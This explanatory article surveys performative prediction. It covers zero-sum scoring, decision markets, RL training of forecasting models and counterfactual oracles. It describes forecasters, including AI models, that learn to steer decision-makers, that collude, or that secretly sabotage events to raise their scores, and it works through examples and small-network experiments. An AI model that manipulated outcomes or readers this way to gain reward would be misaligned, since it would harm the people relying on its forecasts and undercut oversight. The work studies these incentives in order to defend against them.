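As the only forecaster, Ann gained 0.125 by giving a falsely low forecast for the current team. Now that Ben is forecasting too, she loses 0.18 by doing so, because the managers believe him and keep the team. If both give falsely low forecasts, the managers hire the engineers, but neither employee gains, and either could earn 0.18 by forecasting honestly instead.

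The firm has to pay the difference in scores, because a prize for the higher score would reward exaggeration. If Ann and Ben both believe an event has a 70% chance and report that, each has an even chance of the prize. If Ann reports 71% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance to 70%. Under Hudson's scheme, the same exaggeration lowers her expected payment by 0.0002. *WOMAC* (2025), a paper on forecasting competitions, shows more generally that standard contests with yes/no outcomes don't make honesty optimal.

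### Why the managers end up with the best plan

Hudson's model allows any finite number of actions and outcomes, and two or more forecasters who all know the real distributions. Each forecaster receives her own score minus the average of the others' scores. The forecasters are in equilibrium if none of them could raise her expected payment by changing only her own report.

In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a payment of exactly zero. A forecaster who is honest about every plan can't expect less than zero, because under a proper rule no report has a higher expected score than an honest one, whichever plan the managers adopt. Since every forecaster could choose to be honest, no one's expected payment is negative in equilibrium, and because the payments add up to zero, no one's can be positive either.

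This rules out exaggeration. Suppose someone's forecast makes a plan look better than the best plan really is. The managers will then adopt a plan because of a forecast like that. Another forecaster could tell the truth about the adopted plan without changing the managers' decision, since they follow the most optimistic forecast. She would score higher than the exaggerator and have an expected score above zero, which can't happen in equilibrium.

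It also rules out making the best plan look worse than it is. If one forecaster did so, another could report the truth, the managers would adopt the plan, and the honest forecaster would again expect to score more than zero. The managers therefore adopt the best plan in every equilibrium. Every forecaster is also honest about that plan, because any other forecast would score less.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single forecaster who reports one number does best by reporting exactly 70%, so the doctors withhold the care. Asking her for two forecasts, one with the care and one without, doesn't help, because she can claim that the care would raise the risk to 95%. The doctors then withhold it, and her expected quadratic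 score is 0.82 instead of the 0.68 she would get by being honest. With an honest second forecaster, the doctors would provide the care, and the same lie would lower her expected score by 1.125.

The forecasters report the whole distribution of outcomes honestly. Suppose the best plan gives the product an even chance of shipping on time or being cancelled, but Ann reports that it will certainly ship a month late. The aligned rule for a single forecaster would pay her the same for either forecast, but she loses 1.5 when competing against an honest Ben.

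Caspar Oesterheld has questioned how much this adds. A single forecaster with shares in the project will name the best plan and its expected utility, so a second forecaster adds only the rest of the probability distribution. He also suggested a simpler way to use two people. The firm gives one of them shares and asks her to recommend a plan, then pays the other an ordinary proper score for forecasting what will happen under that plan. The forecaster can't affect the recommendation, and the two don't need the same information.

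Hudson replied that this scheme has to reward someone according to the principal's utility, while zero-sum scoring leaves the principal to choose between forecasts. Hudson adds in the paper that the outcome might change what the principal wants or can report. Oesterheld was not convinced, because paying out on shares requires the principal to judge only the outcome that occurs, whereas comparing plans requires judging whole distributions, which can be enormous. But Oesterheld accepted that zero-sum scoring works for a wider range of preferences, including those of a principal who cares about more than expected utility.

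### Averages, disagreements and random choices

Managers who receive conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the gloomier one. Hudson proves that managers with two forecasters can average the forecasts instead, provided the managers' preferences satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom requires that if a manager prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble doesn't reverse the preference.

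With more forecasters, averaging their reports can lead managers to choose the worse plan. Suppose ten employees all give the current team no chance and the engineers 25%. One dissenter can raise the current team's average to at most 10% and bring the engineers' no lower than 22.5%. The managers hire the engineers whatever he does, so nobody can gain by changing a report alone. Hudson's preprint *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can change their reports together. If nine of the ten switched to the truth, the managers would keep the current team and each of the nine would gain about 0.056. Alternatively, the managers can pick one forecaster at random and adopt the plan she rates highest. A lone truth-teller then has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the plan and gaining from it.

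None of these methods makes honesty strictly best for the plans the managers reject, but they limit how far forecasters can lie. Suppose hiring the engineers would give the project a 40% chance of success, and Ann forecasts 20%. Ben can forecast 51%, which persuades the managers to hire the engineers. He is wrong by 11 points and Ann by 20, so he gains 0.056. Ben can profit this way whenever Ann's forecast for the engineers is below 30%.

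To get strict honesty about every plan, the managers can adopt one of the plans on which the forecasts differ, if there are any, and otherwise the plan that looks best. Hudson proves that complete honesty is then the only equilibrium, and in it the managers always take the best plan. However, if the only disagreement is that Ann says 25.1% for the engineers and Ben says 25%, the managers have to hire the engineers, even though the current team is better by both forecasts. Hudson acknowledges that the rule depends on everyone knowing the exact probabilities.

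A less fragile option is for the managers to choose at random among the plans they would be willing to adopt. Hudson shows that with zero-sum scoring and a reasonable method of randomising, forecasters are honest about every plan that might be chosen. Unlike with a single forecaster, the managers can rule out disastrous plans and don't need to divide the score by the plan's chance of adoption, so payments stay small. But the incentive to be honest about a plan shrinks with its chance of adoption. If the managers adopt a plan 1% of the time, misreporting her forecast for it by ten percentage points lowers Ann's score by only 0.0002 on average.

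A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal doesn't have to say which ones are better. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring can achieve quasi-strict properness for every set of preferences the principal might have, though the principal can still add an amount to each forecaster's score that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. The theorem doesn't cover the aligned rules for a single forecaster, which aren't symmetric because they give higher scores for success than for failure.

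The list of actions has to be detailed, because if "add engineers" could mean several things, the forecasters may still influence which version the managers choose. A detailed list can be very long, but Hudson shows how to search it efficiently. The managers split the list in half, ask what would happen if they continued the search in each half, and repeat with the better one. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 actions. If a forecaster first predicts which action the managers will finally choose, the managers need only compare that action with all the others as a group.

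Competition can also make a published forecast honest when the forecast changes the outcome. In the bank example, suppose Ann's forecast is published, and Ben reads it before submitting a sealed one. He reports the chance of a run once her forecast is public, so Ann's score is minus twice the square of her error. Forecasting a run with certainty, her best report under the quadratic rule, now scores about −0.006. All three honest forecasts score zero, as they do when the score uses several outcomes, so she still has no reason to avoid the one that ruins the bank.

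### Training models to compete

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. Each problem had eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a separate, randomly generated network determined the real probabilities. A simulated principal with random preferences was more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility under the forecasts. Hudson deliberately encouraged manipulation by training the forecasting models to improve their scores partly through their forecasts' effect on the principal's choice.

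The first experiment compared three ways of training:

- The baseline model received an ordinary logarithmic score.
- In the "exact" version of zero-sum training, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts.
- In the other version, Hudson randomly switched off different parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other.

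The baseline model became the most accurate about the actions the principal chose, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off early. Under both kinds of zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept rising, and both ended higher than with the baseline. The differences were statistically significant.

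The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two zero-sum methods with a simpler remedy, which blocks the part of the training signal that passes through the principal's choice. All three reduced the manipulation. The exact zero-sum method performed about as well as the simpler remedy. The other zero-sum method, competition between two different forecasts, worked faster and achieved higher accuracy and utility, though its advantage was statistically significant only over the simpler remedy. Hudson suspects that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get a neglected action chosen.

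The exact method predictably matched the simple remedy. When two forecasts are identical, they score equally for every action, so changing the principal's choice can't change the difference between their scores. The training signal through the choice is therefore zero, just as if Hudson had blocked it. These experiments confirm that the cancellation works in practice, but they don't show how two forecasters with plans of their own would behave. The principal also chose at random, whereas the main theorem is about a principal who always takes the best-looking action. Hudson found no major changes when the principal averaged the forecasts or considered only the better half of the actions, or when the models trained on a quadratic score.

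### When one forecaster knows more

The cancellation depends on Ann and Ben being equally accurate. Suppose the chance of success is 50% with the current team and 45% with the engineers. Ann knows both figures, but Ben thinks the engineers would cut the chance to 10%. If both report what they believe, the managers keep the current team and Ann gets nothing. If she instead reports a 51% chance with the engineers, the managers hire them, and she expects to gain 0.238 because her forecast is much closer than Ben's to the true 45%.

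The damage is limited if Ben is right about the best plan, because Ann then can't gain by steering the managers to a plan that is worse by more than Ben's error about it. To get the worse plan chosen, she has to exaggerate how good it is by at least the gap between the two plans, and she gains only if her exaggeration is smaller than Ben's error.

Ben can do more harm by being too optimistic. If he thinks the engineers would give the project a 60% chance when the truth is 25%, the managers believe him and hire the engineers, and Ann earns 0.245 from his mistake without lying. If the managers averaged the two forecasts and Ann were honest, they would keep the current team. But she could report 41%, which would raise the average forecast for the engineers to 50.5%. The managers would then hire the engineers, and Ann would gain 0.194.

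Decision markets, which pay each person for improving on the previous forecast, have the same problem. Suppose the market puts the engineers' chance of success at 60% and the current team's at 50%, and Ann, who trades last, knows that the engineers' real chance is 25%. If she corrects the estimate fully, the managers keep the current team and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for that plan. If she lowers the estimate only to 51%, they hire the engineers and she earns 0.11 on average. The aligned rule with G(p) = p² would still pay her half as much. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty in these markets when the managers adopt the plan with the best final forecast.

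Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, the page for a grant that funded the work, includes Hudson's closing report. Hudson found a way to structure decision markets to avoid the problem, but cut the result from the paper for lack of space. Extending the main theorem to forecasters with private information proved harder, and Hudson doubts that a solution exists without unrealistic assumptions. Private information made no difference in the toy experiments. It is also less of a concern if both forecasters are versions of the same AI model, because they have access to the same information.

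Identical forecasters raise a different problem. If Ann is sure that Ben's report will match hers, she expects a score of zero whatever she reports, so she has no reason to be honest. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed.

### Collusion

Ann and Ben's payments always add up to zero, so together they can't make money from the firm by colluding, but they don't lose any either. They could agree to do no research and report 50% for every plan, or to talk down the current team as a favour to a contractor who supplies engineers.

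The only deterrent to such a deal is the temptation to break it. When both of them understate the current team's chance at 20%, either could gain 0.18 points by telling the truth, which is worth $36 at $200 a point. The contractor could therefore keep them to the deal by paying each a little more than $36. If Ann instead held a 1% share in a $10 million project, cutting its chance of success from 50% to 25% would cost her $25,000 on average.

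The deal is also easier to keep if the forecasters work together often. A forecaster who breaks it gains once but may lose the benefits of future deals. Hudson's equilibrium concerns a single round, so it doesn't cover promises or threats about later rounds.

### Secret sabotage

Zero-sum scoring removes a forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome through the managers' choice, because both forecasters can anticipate the effect of that choice. But a forecaster still has an incentive to influence the outcome in secret.

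Suppose Ann and Ben both believe the product has a 50% chance of shipping on time. Ben reports 50%, while Ann reports 100% and then secretly makes sure it ships on time. Her quadratic score is 1 and his is 0.5, so she gains 0.5. She would gain the same by reporting 0% and wrecking the product.

Competition can make sabotage more attractive than it is for a single forecaster. If Ben gives success a probability of b, Ann gains 2(1 − b)² by secretly guaranteeing success and 2b² by secretly guaranteeing failure.

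| Ben's forecast of success | Ann's gain from guaranteeing success | Ann's gain from guaranteeing failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 |

If Ann were the only forecaster and gave the project an 80% chance of success, she would gain 0.32 by guaranteeing either result. When she competes with Ben, she gains sixteen times as much by guaranteeing failure as by guaranteeing success, because Ben doesn't expect failure. Her gain from causing failure grows as the project becomes more likely to succeed.

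Starting from an aligned rule doesn't prevent this. Under the rule with G(p) = p², a single forecaster who expects an 80% chance of success loses 0.64 by guaranteeing failure. If the firm subtracts Ben's score from Ann's, Ann gains 0.64 by guaranteeing failure, because she reports 0% and scores zero while Ben scores −0.64.

If Ben found out about the sabotage before reporting, he would also report 0%, and Ann would gain nothing from it. She benefits from whatever makes his forecast worse than hers, so she could also gain by hiding information from him or misleading him.

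### Scoring forecasts against other evidence

The firm could pay employees for forecasting something other than the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider managers who have evidence of their own, such as a private test of one of the plans. The employees forecast the test result, and the managers score these forecasts before deciding what to do. The decision can't affect the scores, so the managers can always adopt the plan that looks best.

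In the simulations, each piece of evidence was favourable two-thirds of the time for a plan that would succeed and one-third of the time for a plan that would fail. An employee who starts with no opinion and sees favourable evidence should give the plan a 67% chance of success and the managers' test a 56% chance of being favourable. She reports 56%, and managers who know how reliable the evidence is can calculate the 67% from her report. The employees forecast in turn, and the managers pay them as in a decision market.

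Wang and Pfeiffer tested a system with three learning agents and two possible actions. After about five million rounds, the principal, which was also learning, chose successful actions as often as a statistical model with access to all the evidence.

If the managers have no evidence, they can offer an adviser a share of the profits in exchange for hers, and ask everyone else to forecast what she saw. Or they can ask two people for their evidence and reward them for agreeing, with a correction that stops them from always giving the same answer. Wang and Pfeiffer note that the people supplying the evidence must not collude with each other or with the forecasters.

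This payment, like a score for forecasting an outside laboratory's test, gives an employee no reason to sabotage the launch. She could still gain by tampering with the test. She also has no reason to report a defect that the test can't detect, even if she is sure the defect will delay the launch.

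## What do the results imply for training AI forecasters?

A model trained on past events can't change them, so its training can't reward it for influencing them in harmful ways. Language models are first trained this way, on existing text. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the logarithmic rule scores the probability it gave to the token that does come next. If "late" follows "the launch was" in 30% of similar passages, the model gets its best average score by giving "late" a 30% probability.

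The honest expected score still varies from passage to passage, because a standard contract is easier to predict than a poem. But the model can't choose which passage it predicts, so training changes only the report p in S(p, q), as the classical theory assumes.

### Forecasting models trained on real questions

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to further train language models on questions about real events. The model attempts a question several times, a formula scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. With two outcomes, this is the quadratic rule on a different scale.

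Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose answers were already known. They also tested the model's forecasts as bets, but only in a simulation. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, thought waiting for new events was too slow, so they had a language model write questions from old news articles. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes training on past questions with research notes prepared in advance.

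*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the training questions from *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays past events. The model did its own research but could read only archived articles available by the forecast date.

Two other teams used events that were still open. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on questions due to resolve the next day. Their system sent out the questions at eight each evening, stored the forecasts, then looked up the results about 24 hours later and updated the models. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) left outcomes out of the reward and had another language model grade the forecaster's reasoning.

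| Work | Training questions | Reward | Result | Could forecasts affect the outcomes that set the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 from Polymarket, plus 100,000 synthetic | Brier | Brier error fell from 0.215 to 0.190 (OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market prices: 0.151) | No |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news articles | Accuracy and Brier | An 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones | No |
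| Mantic | About 10,000 past questions | Brier | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 (0 for always saying 50%, 100 for perfect foresight) | No |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 past Polymarket events | Brier | Brier error fell from 0.731 to 0.626 | No |
| Han and colleagues | 500 live questions a day for eight days | Brier | Accuracy and calibration improved | In principle |
| Chai and colleagues | Open questions | Grades for reasoning | Brier error of 0.151 (untrained model: 0.198; GPT-5.5: 0.184) | No, because outcomes don't enter the reward |

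The tests differ, so figures in different rows aren't comparable.

Han and colleagues' models had little chance to influence anything. Their only tool was web search, and one sample question was whether the day's high in Dallas would be 84–85°F. What people will say is easier for a forecast to influence. Turtel and colleagues quote a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. A speaker who had seen the forecast could determine the outcome by choosing his words.

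Chai and colleagues left outcomes out of the reward because they arrive late and reveal little about the quality of the reasoning. In a check of 150 attempts at 30 Polymarket questions, attempts with faulty reasoning were correct about as often as those with sound reasoning. Their grader scores things like the choice of searches and whether the evidence supports the probability, and gives −1 for serious faults such as invented facts. A model rewarded this way gains nothing by changing an event, though it may gain by making its reasoning look better to the grader than it is.

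This protection can fail if the grades match the expected final reward. Chai and colleagues prove that training on such grades would push the model in the same direction, on average, as training on the final reward, with less noise. If that reward were a Brier score, the grades would bring back the incentive to make events predictable. To avoid this, the grades must not depend on how certain the event is.

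*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) instead treats prices on busy prediction markets as the correct answers. It reports that this works better than using final outcomes, which depend partly on chance. If the reward is minus the squared gap between forecast and price, a forecaster that matches a price of 50% already gets the best possible score, so it has no reason to make the event more certain. But if the prices were live rather than already recorded, the forecaster could gain by moving them towards its forecast, and a published forecast can probably move a price more easily than it can affect the event.

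*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that past questions may appear in the model's original training text, so the model may simply remember the answers. Live questions prevent this, which is one of Han and colleagues' reasons for using them.

### How training can spoil a proper reward

Even when the outcomes are fixed, GRPO, a common training method, can turn a proper reward into one that encourages overconfidence. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

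Ye and colleagues prove that, with fixed outcomes, subtracting the average does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation pulls the model away from the real probabilities q_k and towards probabilities proportional to

q_k / σ_k

where σ_k measures how much the attempts' scores differ if outcome k occurs. (The exact formula has a small constant in the denominator.)

Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's attempts cluster around 80%. A small difference between two forecasts changes the Brier score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The division cancels this fourfold difference, so cases where the event doesn't happen count for too little, and training pushes the model's forecast towards 94%. The distortion is even stronger at 94%, so the forecast keeps rising towards certainty.

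Turtel and colleagues saw this effect. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. All four teams that trained on past outcomes left out the division in their main models.

### What changes when the model can affect the outcome

Ye and colleagues split a model's shortfall from the best possible score into two parts. One comes from failing to find the available evidence, and the other from misjudging the evidence the model found. A higher score means their sum has shrunk, but only because the best possible score doesn't depend on what the model does.

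A model that can affect events can raise the best possible expected score. Suppose a product has an 80% chance of shipping on time. A perfect forecast then has an expected score of 0.68 under the quadratic rule. A model that made a delay certain and then reported a 10% chance of shipping on time would score 0.98, even though its forecast was off by 10 percentage points.

Chandak and colleagues' reward would also have a different effect if the model could influence the outcome. Their model names an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and gives a probability q that the answer is right. The Brier part of the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the same formula as the aligned rule for two outcomes, except that "success" means that the model's own answer is right. On past news, the reward encourages the model to name the most likely person.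 A model that could influence the appointment would gain by getting the person it named into office.

### Training that settles on fixed points

Live, published forecasts don't always create this incentive, because some training methods ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several training methods that adjust the forecast while treating the outcome distribution as fixed.

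Repeated risk minimisation is the simplest. The developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, finds the forecast that would have scored best against those results, and publishes that next. Under a strictly proper rule, the next forecast is the real chance that the last one produced:

p_{t+1} = f(p_t)

Suppose a model takes over the employee's job of posting forecasts on the office wall, and posting a forecast p makes the real chance f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3). If it first posts 80%, the real chance becomes 40%, so it posts 40% next. Its following forecasts are 32%, 30.4% and 30.08%, approaching the honest 30%. A forecaster who maximised the quadratic score would post 23.3%.

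The bank example has three fixed points, and which one training reaches depends on the starting forecast. If the first forecast is a 59% chance of a run, later forecasts fall towards 10%. If it is 61%, they rise towards 90%. Training doesn't select for the more predictable future, because it involves no comparison between the scores at 10% and 90%. It also doesn't take into account the consequences for depositors, and a two-point difference in the first forecast can determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

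Repeated gradient descent takes small steps in the same way. (With scores as rewards, the steps go uphill.) At each step, the developer asks how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and the outcomes had followed the same distribution. For two outcomes, that rate of change is

g′(p)(f(p) − p)

where g is the slope of G. It is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so each step moves the forecast towards the current real chance. The full effect of a change in the forecast on the expected score has an extra term, f′(p)g(p), which is the reward for influence. At the honest 30%, the first expression is zero and the extra term is −0.16 under the quadratic rule. Training that includes the extra term would therefore lower the forecast, while repeated gradient descent leaves it alone.

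The developer can leave that term out without knowing f. They publish a forecast, record the outcome, and differentiate the score formula with that outcome held fixed. On average, this gives the first expression. Ordinary training like this can therefore move toward an honest forecast even when the forecasts are published and affect the outcome.

Training doesn't always settle on a forecast. Hudson points out that it never would in the intensive care example, where the risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and the threshold for providing it is a forecast of 70%. Forecasts below the threshold prove too low and those above it too high, so training pushes the forecast back and forth across 70%. With small training steps under the quadratic rule, these patients would get the extra care only about two-sevenths of the time.

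No-regret learning reaches a similar result by changing what the forecaster is compared with. A forecaster's regret is the amount by which a rival would have outscored it on the same outcomes, if the rival knew the real chances that the forecaster's reports produced but couldn't see the outcomes in advance. In the bank example, a forecaster that always announces that a run is certain outscores every honest one. But a rival who reported the real chance of 94.6% would outscore that forecaster by about 0.006 each time, so its regret keeps growing, whereas an honest forecaster has no regret on average at any of the three fixed points.

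Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret shrinks to zero exactly when its average error does. Regret compares the forecaster's score with a rival's, and the result depends on judging the rival by the outcomes that the forecaster caused. If the rival's own forecasts could change the outcomes, minimising regret would again favour the highest-scoring forecast, whether or not it was honest.

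Splitting the influence among many forecasters also helps. Suppose the number on the office wall is the equally weighted average of 100 models' forecasts. If each model maximises its own quadratic score while taking the others' forecasts as given, they report about 29.95%.

### Why reinforcement learning is different

Reinforcement learning normally rewards forecasts for influencing the outcome, because it tries different forecasts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, whatever the reason for their score. In the office wall example, it would therefore favour 23.3% over the honest 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, seek the performatively optimal forecast in this way. The methods used to train the forecasting models in the table could therefore reward influence if developers applied them to live, published forecasts. Boeken and colleagues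 propose scoring the gap between forecast and reality, which would remove the reward for influence when several outcomes follow each forecast.

GRPO may remove much of the incentive to influence the outcome. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the office forecast and the firm posts one of them at random. All four are scored against the same product's outcome, so if the posted forecast is gloomy, its effect on the outcome changes the scores of all four. Subtracting the group's average score then works much like zero-sum scoring, and in this example training settles on the honest 30%. Han and colleagues' system should have this protection too, because it scores four attempts at each question against the same real event. The protection would disappear if each attempt had its own outcome, as in a simulator.

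Like zero-sum scoring, scoring each attempt against its group's average fails if one attempt involves secret interference. An attempt that used a tool to make the event certain, and forecast it accordingly, would score above the average, and training would reinforce it. Developers therefore need to be more careful about giving a forecasting agent email, money or control of a computer than about letting it search the web.

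### Four ways the incentive can arise unintended

A developer may avoid rewarding influence directly and still end up with a model that seeks it. Hudson identifies four ways this could happen.

A developer might build the model to consider several possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, or the model might learn to do this. If it accounts for how readers will respond, it will choose the same forecast as a deliberate manipulator would, even if the training method never differentiated through that response.

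Selection between models can have the same effect. Suppose a company trains fifty models by repeated gradient descent, each to forecast runs on a different bank, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 91%. Some models settle at 10% and others at 91%. All are honest, but those at 91% score slightly higher on average. If the company keeps the highest scorers and copies them, it selects the models whose forecasts ruin banks. Customers could do the same by choosing the forecaster with the best record. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a related problem in which a developer tries many training methods and keeps the one with the highest total score, which favours methods that exploit the forecasts' influence on outcomes.

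A model trained on past questions may also learn to report whatever will score best rather than the real chance. The two rules give the same answers on past questions, so a developer can't tell from the training data which one the model has learned. They differ only when a forecast can change the outcome.

Finally, developers may create powerful models without using gradients. The reassuring results about repeated gradient descent would then not apply.

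### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a way to keep the reward independent of readers' reactions. Their counterfactual oracle is a forecasting system that earns a score only when nobody reads its forecast. A random draw that the system can't predict determines whether each forecast is hidden or shown to people. If the forecast is hidden, the developer scores it once the outcome is known. If people read it, the system gets a fixed reward whatever the outcome.

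Let ε be the chance that the forecast stays hidden, and q₀ the distribution of outcomes when nobody reads it. Apart from a constant, the system's expected reward is

ε·S(p, q₀)

Readers can't affect q₀, so under a strictly proper rule the system gets its highest expected score by reporting it. The principal doesn't need to know how people respond to forecasts or which outcomes are good.

The main drawback of scoring only hidden forecasts is that training data accumulates slowly. If the system hides one forecast in a hundred, 500 questions a day yield five scored forecasts, and collecting 10,000 takes about five and a half years, compared with 20 days under ordinary scoring. Hiding more forecasts speeds up training, but people must make more decisions without them. In the intensive care example, a patient whose forecast is hidden might not receive life-saving care.

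The answer also describes what would happen if nobody saw it. For those patients, the system would report a 90% risk of death. Doctors who read this would provide the extra care, and only 20% of the patients would die. The forecast would be useful as a warning, but it would greatly overestimate how many patients die once doctors have acted on it.

Training on past questions offers much the same protection without waiting for events to resolve, because the events took place without anyone reading the new model's forecasts. Past questions are also easy to collect, though they can't show how the model performs on future events. Neither method makes it safe to let a forecaster act, because an agent that could secretly make an event certain would still score higher by doing so, even when nobody read its forecast.

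### From the best score to learned behaviour

The impossibility theorems concern which behaviour scores best. Whether a trained model will behave that way is a separate question.

Training might never find the dishonest forecast that scores higher. In the office wall example, reporting 23.3% instead of 30% raises the expected score by only about 0.005 points, while chance typically moves a single score by about 0.4. A developer comparing separate trials of the two forecasts would need about 13,000 of each before the expected difference was as large as the standard error of the measured difference. A model could learn to misreport more easily if its forecasts had more influence on outcomes, or if the same kind of misreport raised its score on many questions. A model that understands how its readers respond to forecasts might work out what to misreport without trial and error.

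Training a model on a score also does not mean that the model will pursue that score. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that even if the incentives are right on every training example, the model may optimise something else when it makes new predictions. The model might therefore be honest or dishonest whether its training reward was sound or flawed.

Hudson's small networks learned to steer a simulated principal, but their training was designed to encourage this. The training runs on real questions include no measured case of a model changing an event that determined its reward. Four of them used events that were already over, and Chai and colleagues' reward did not depend on outcomes. Han and colleagues scored live forecasts but report no test of whether the forecasts had any influence.

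A developer could run such a test by publishing a random half of a model's forecasts and comparing outcomes between the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point shift in events with about a 30% chance of happening, the developer would need roughly 33,000 forecasts in each half, which would take more than four months at 500 questions a day. An effect might show up much sooner on questions where a single reader can decide the outcome, such as whether a politician will use a particular word.
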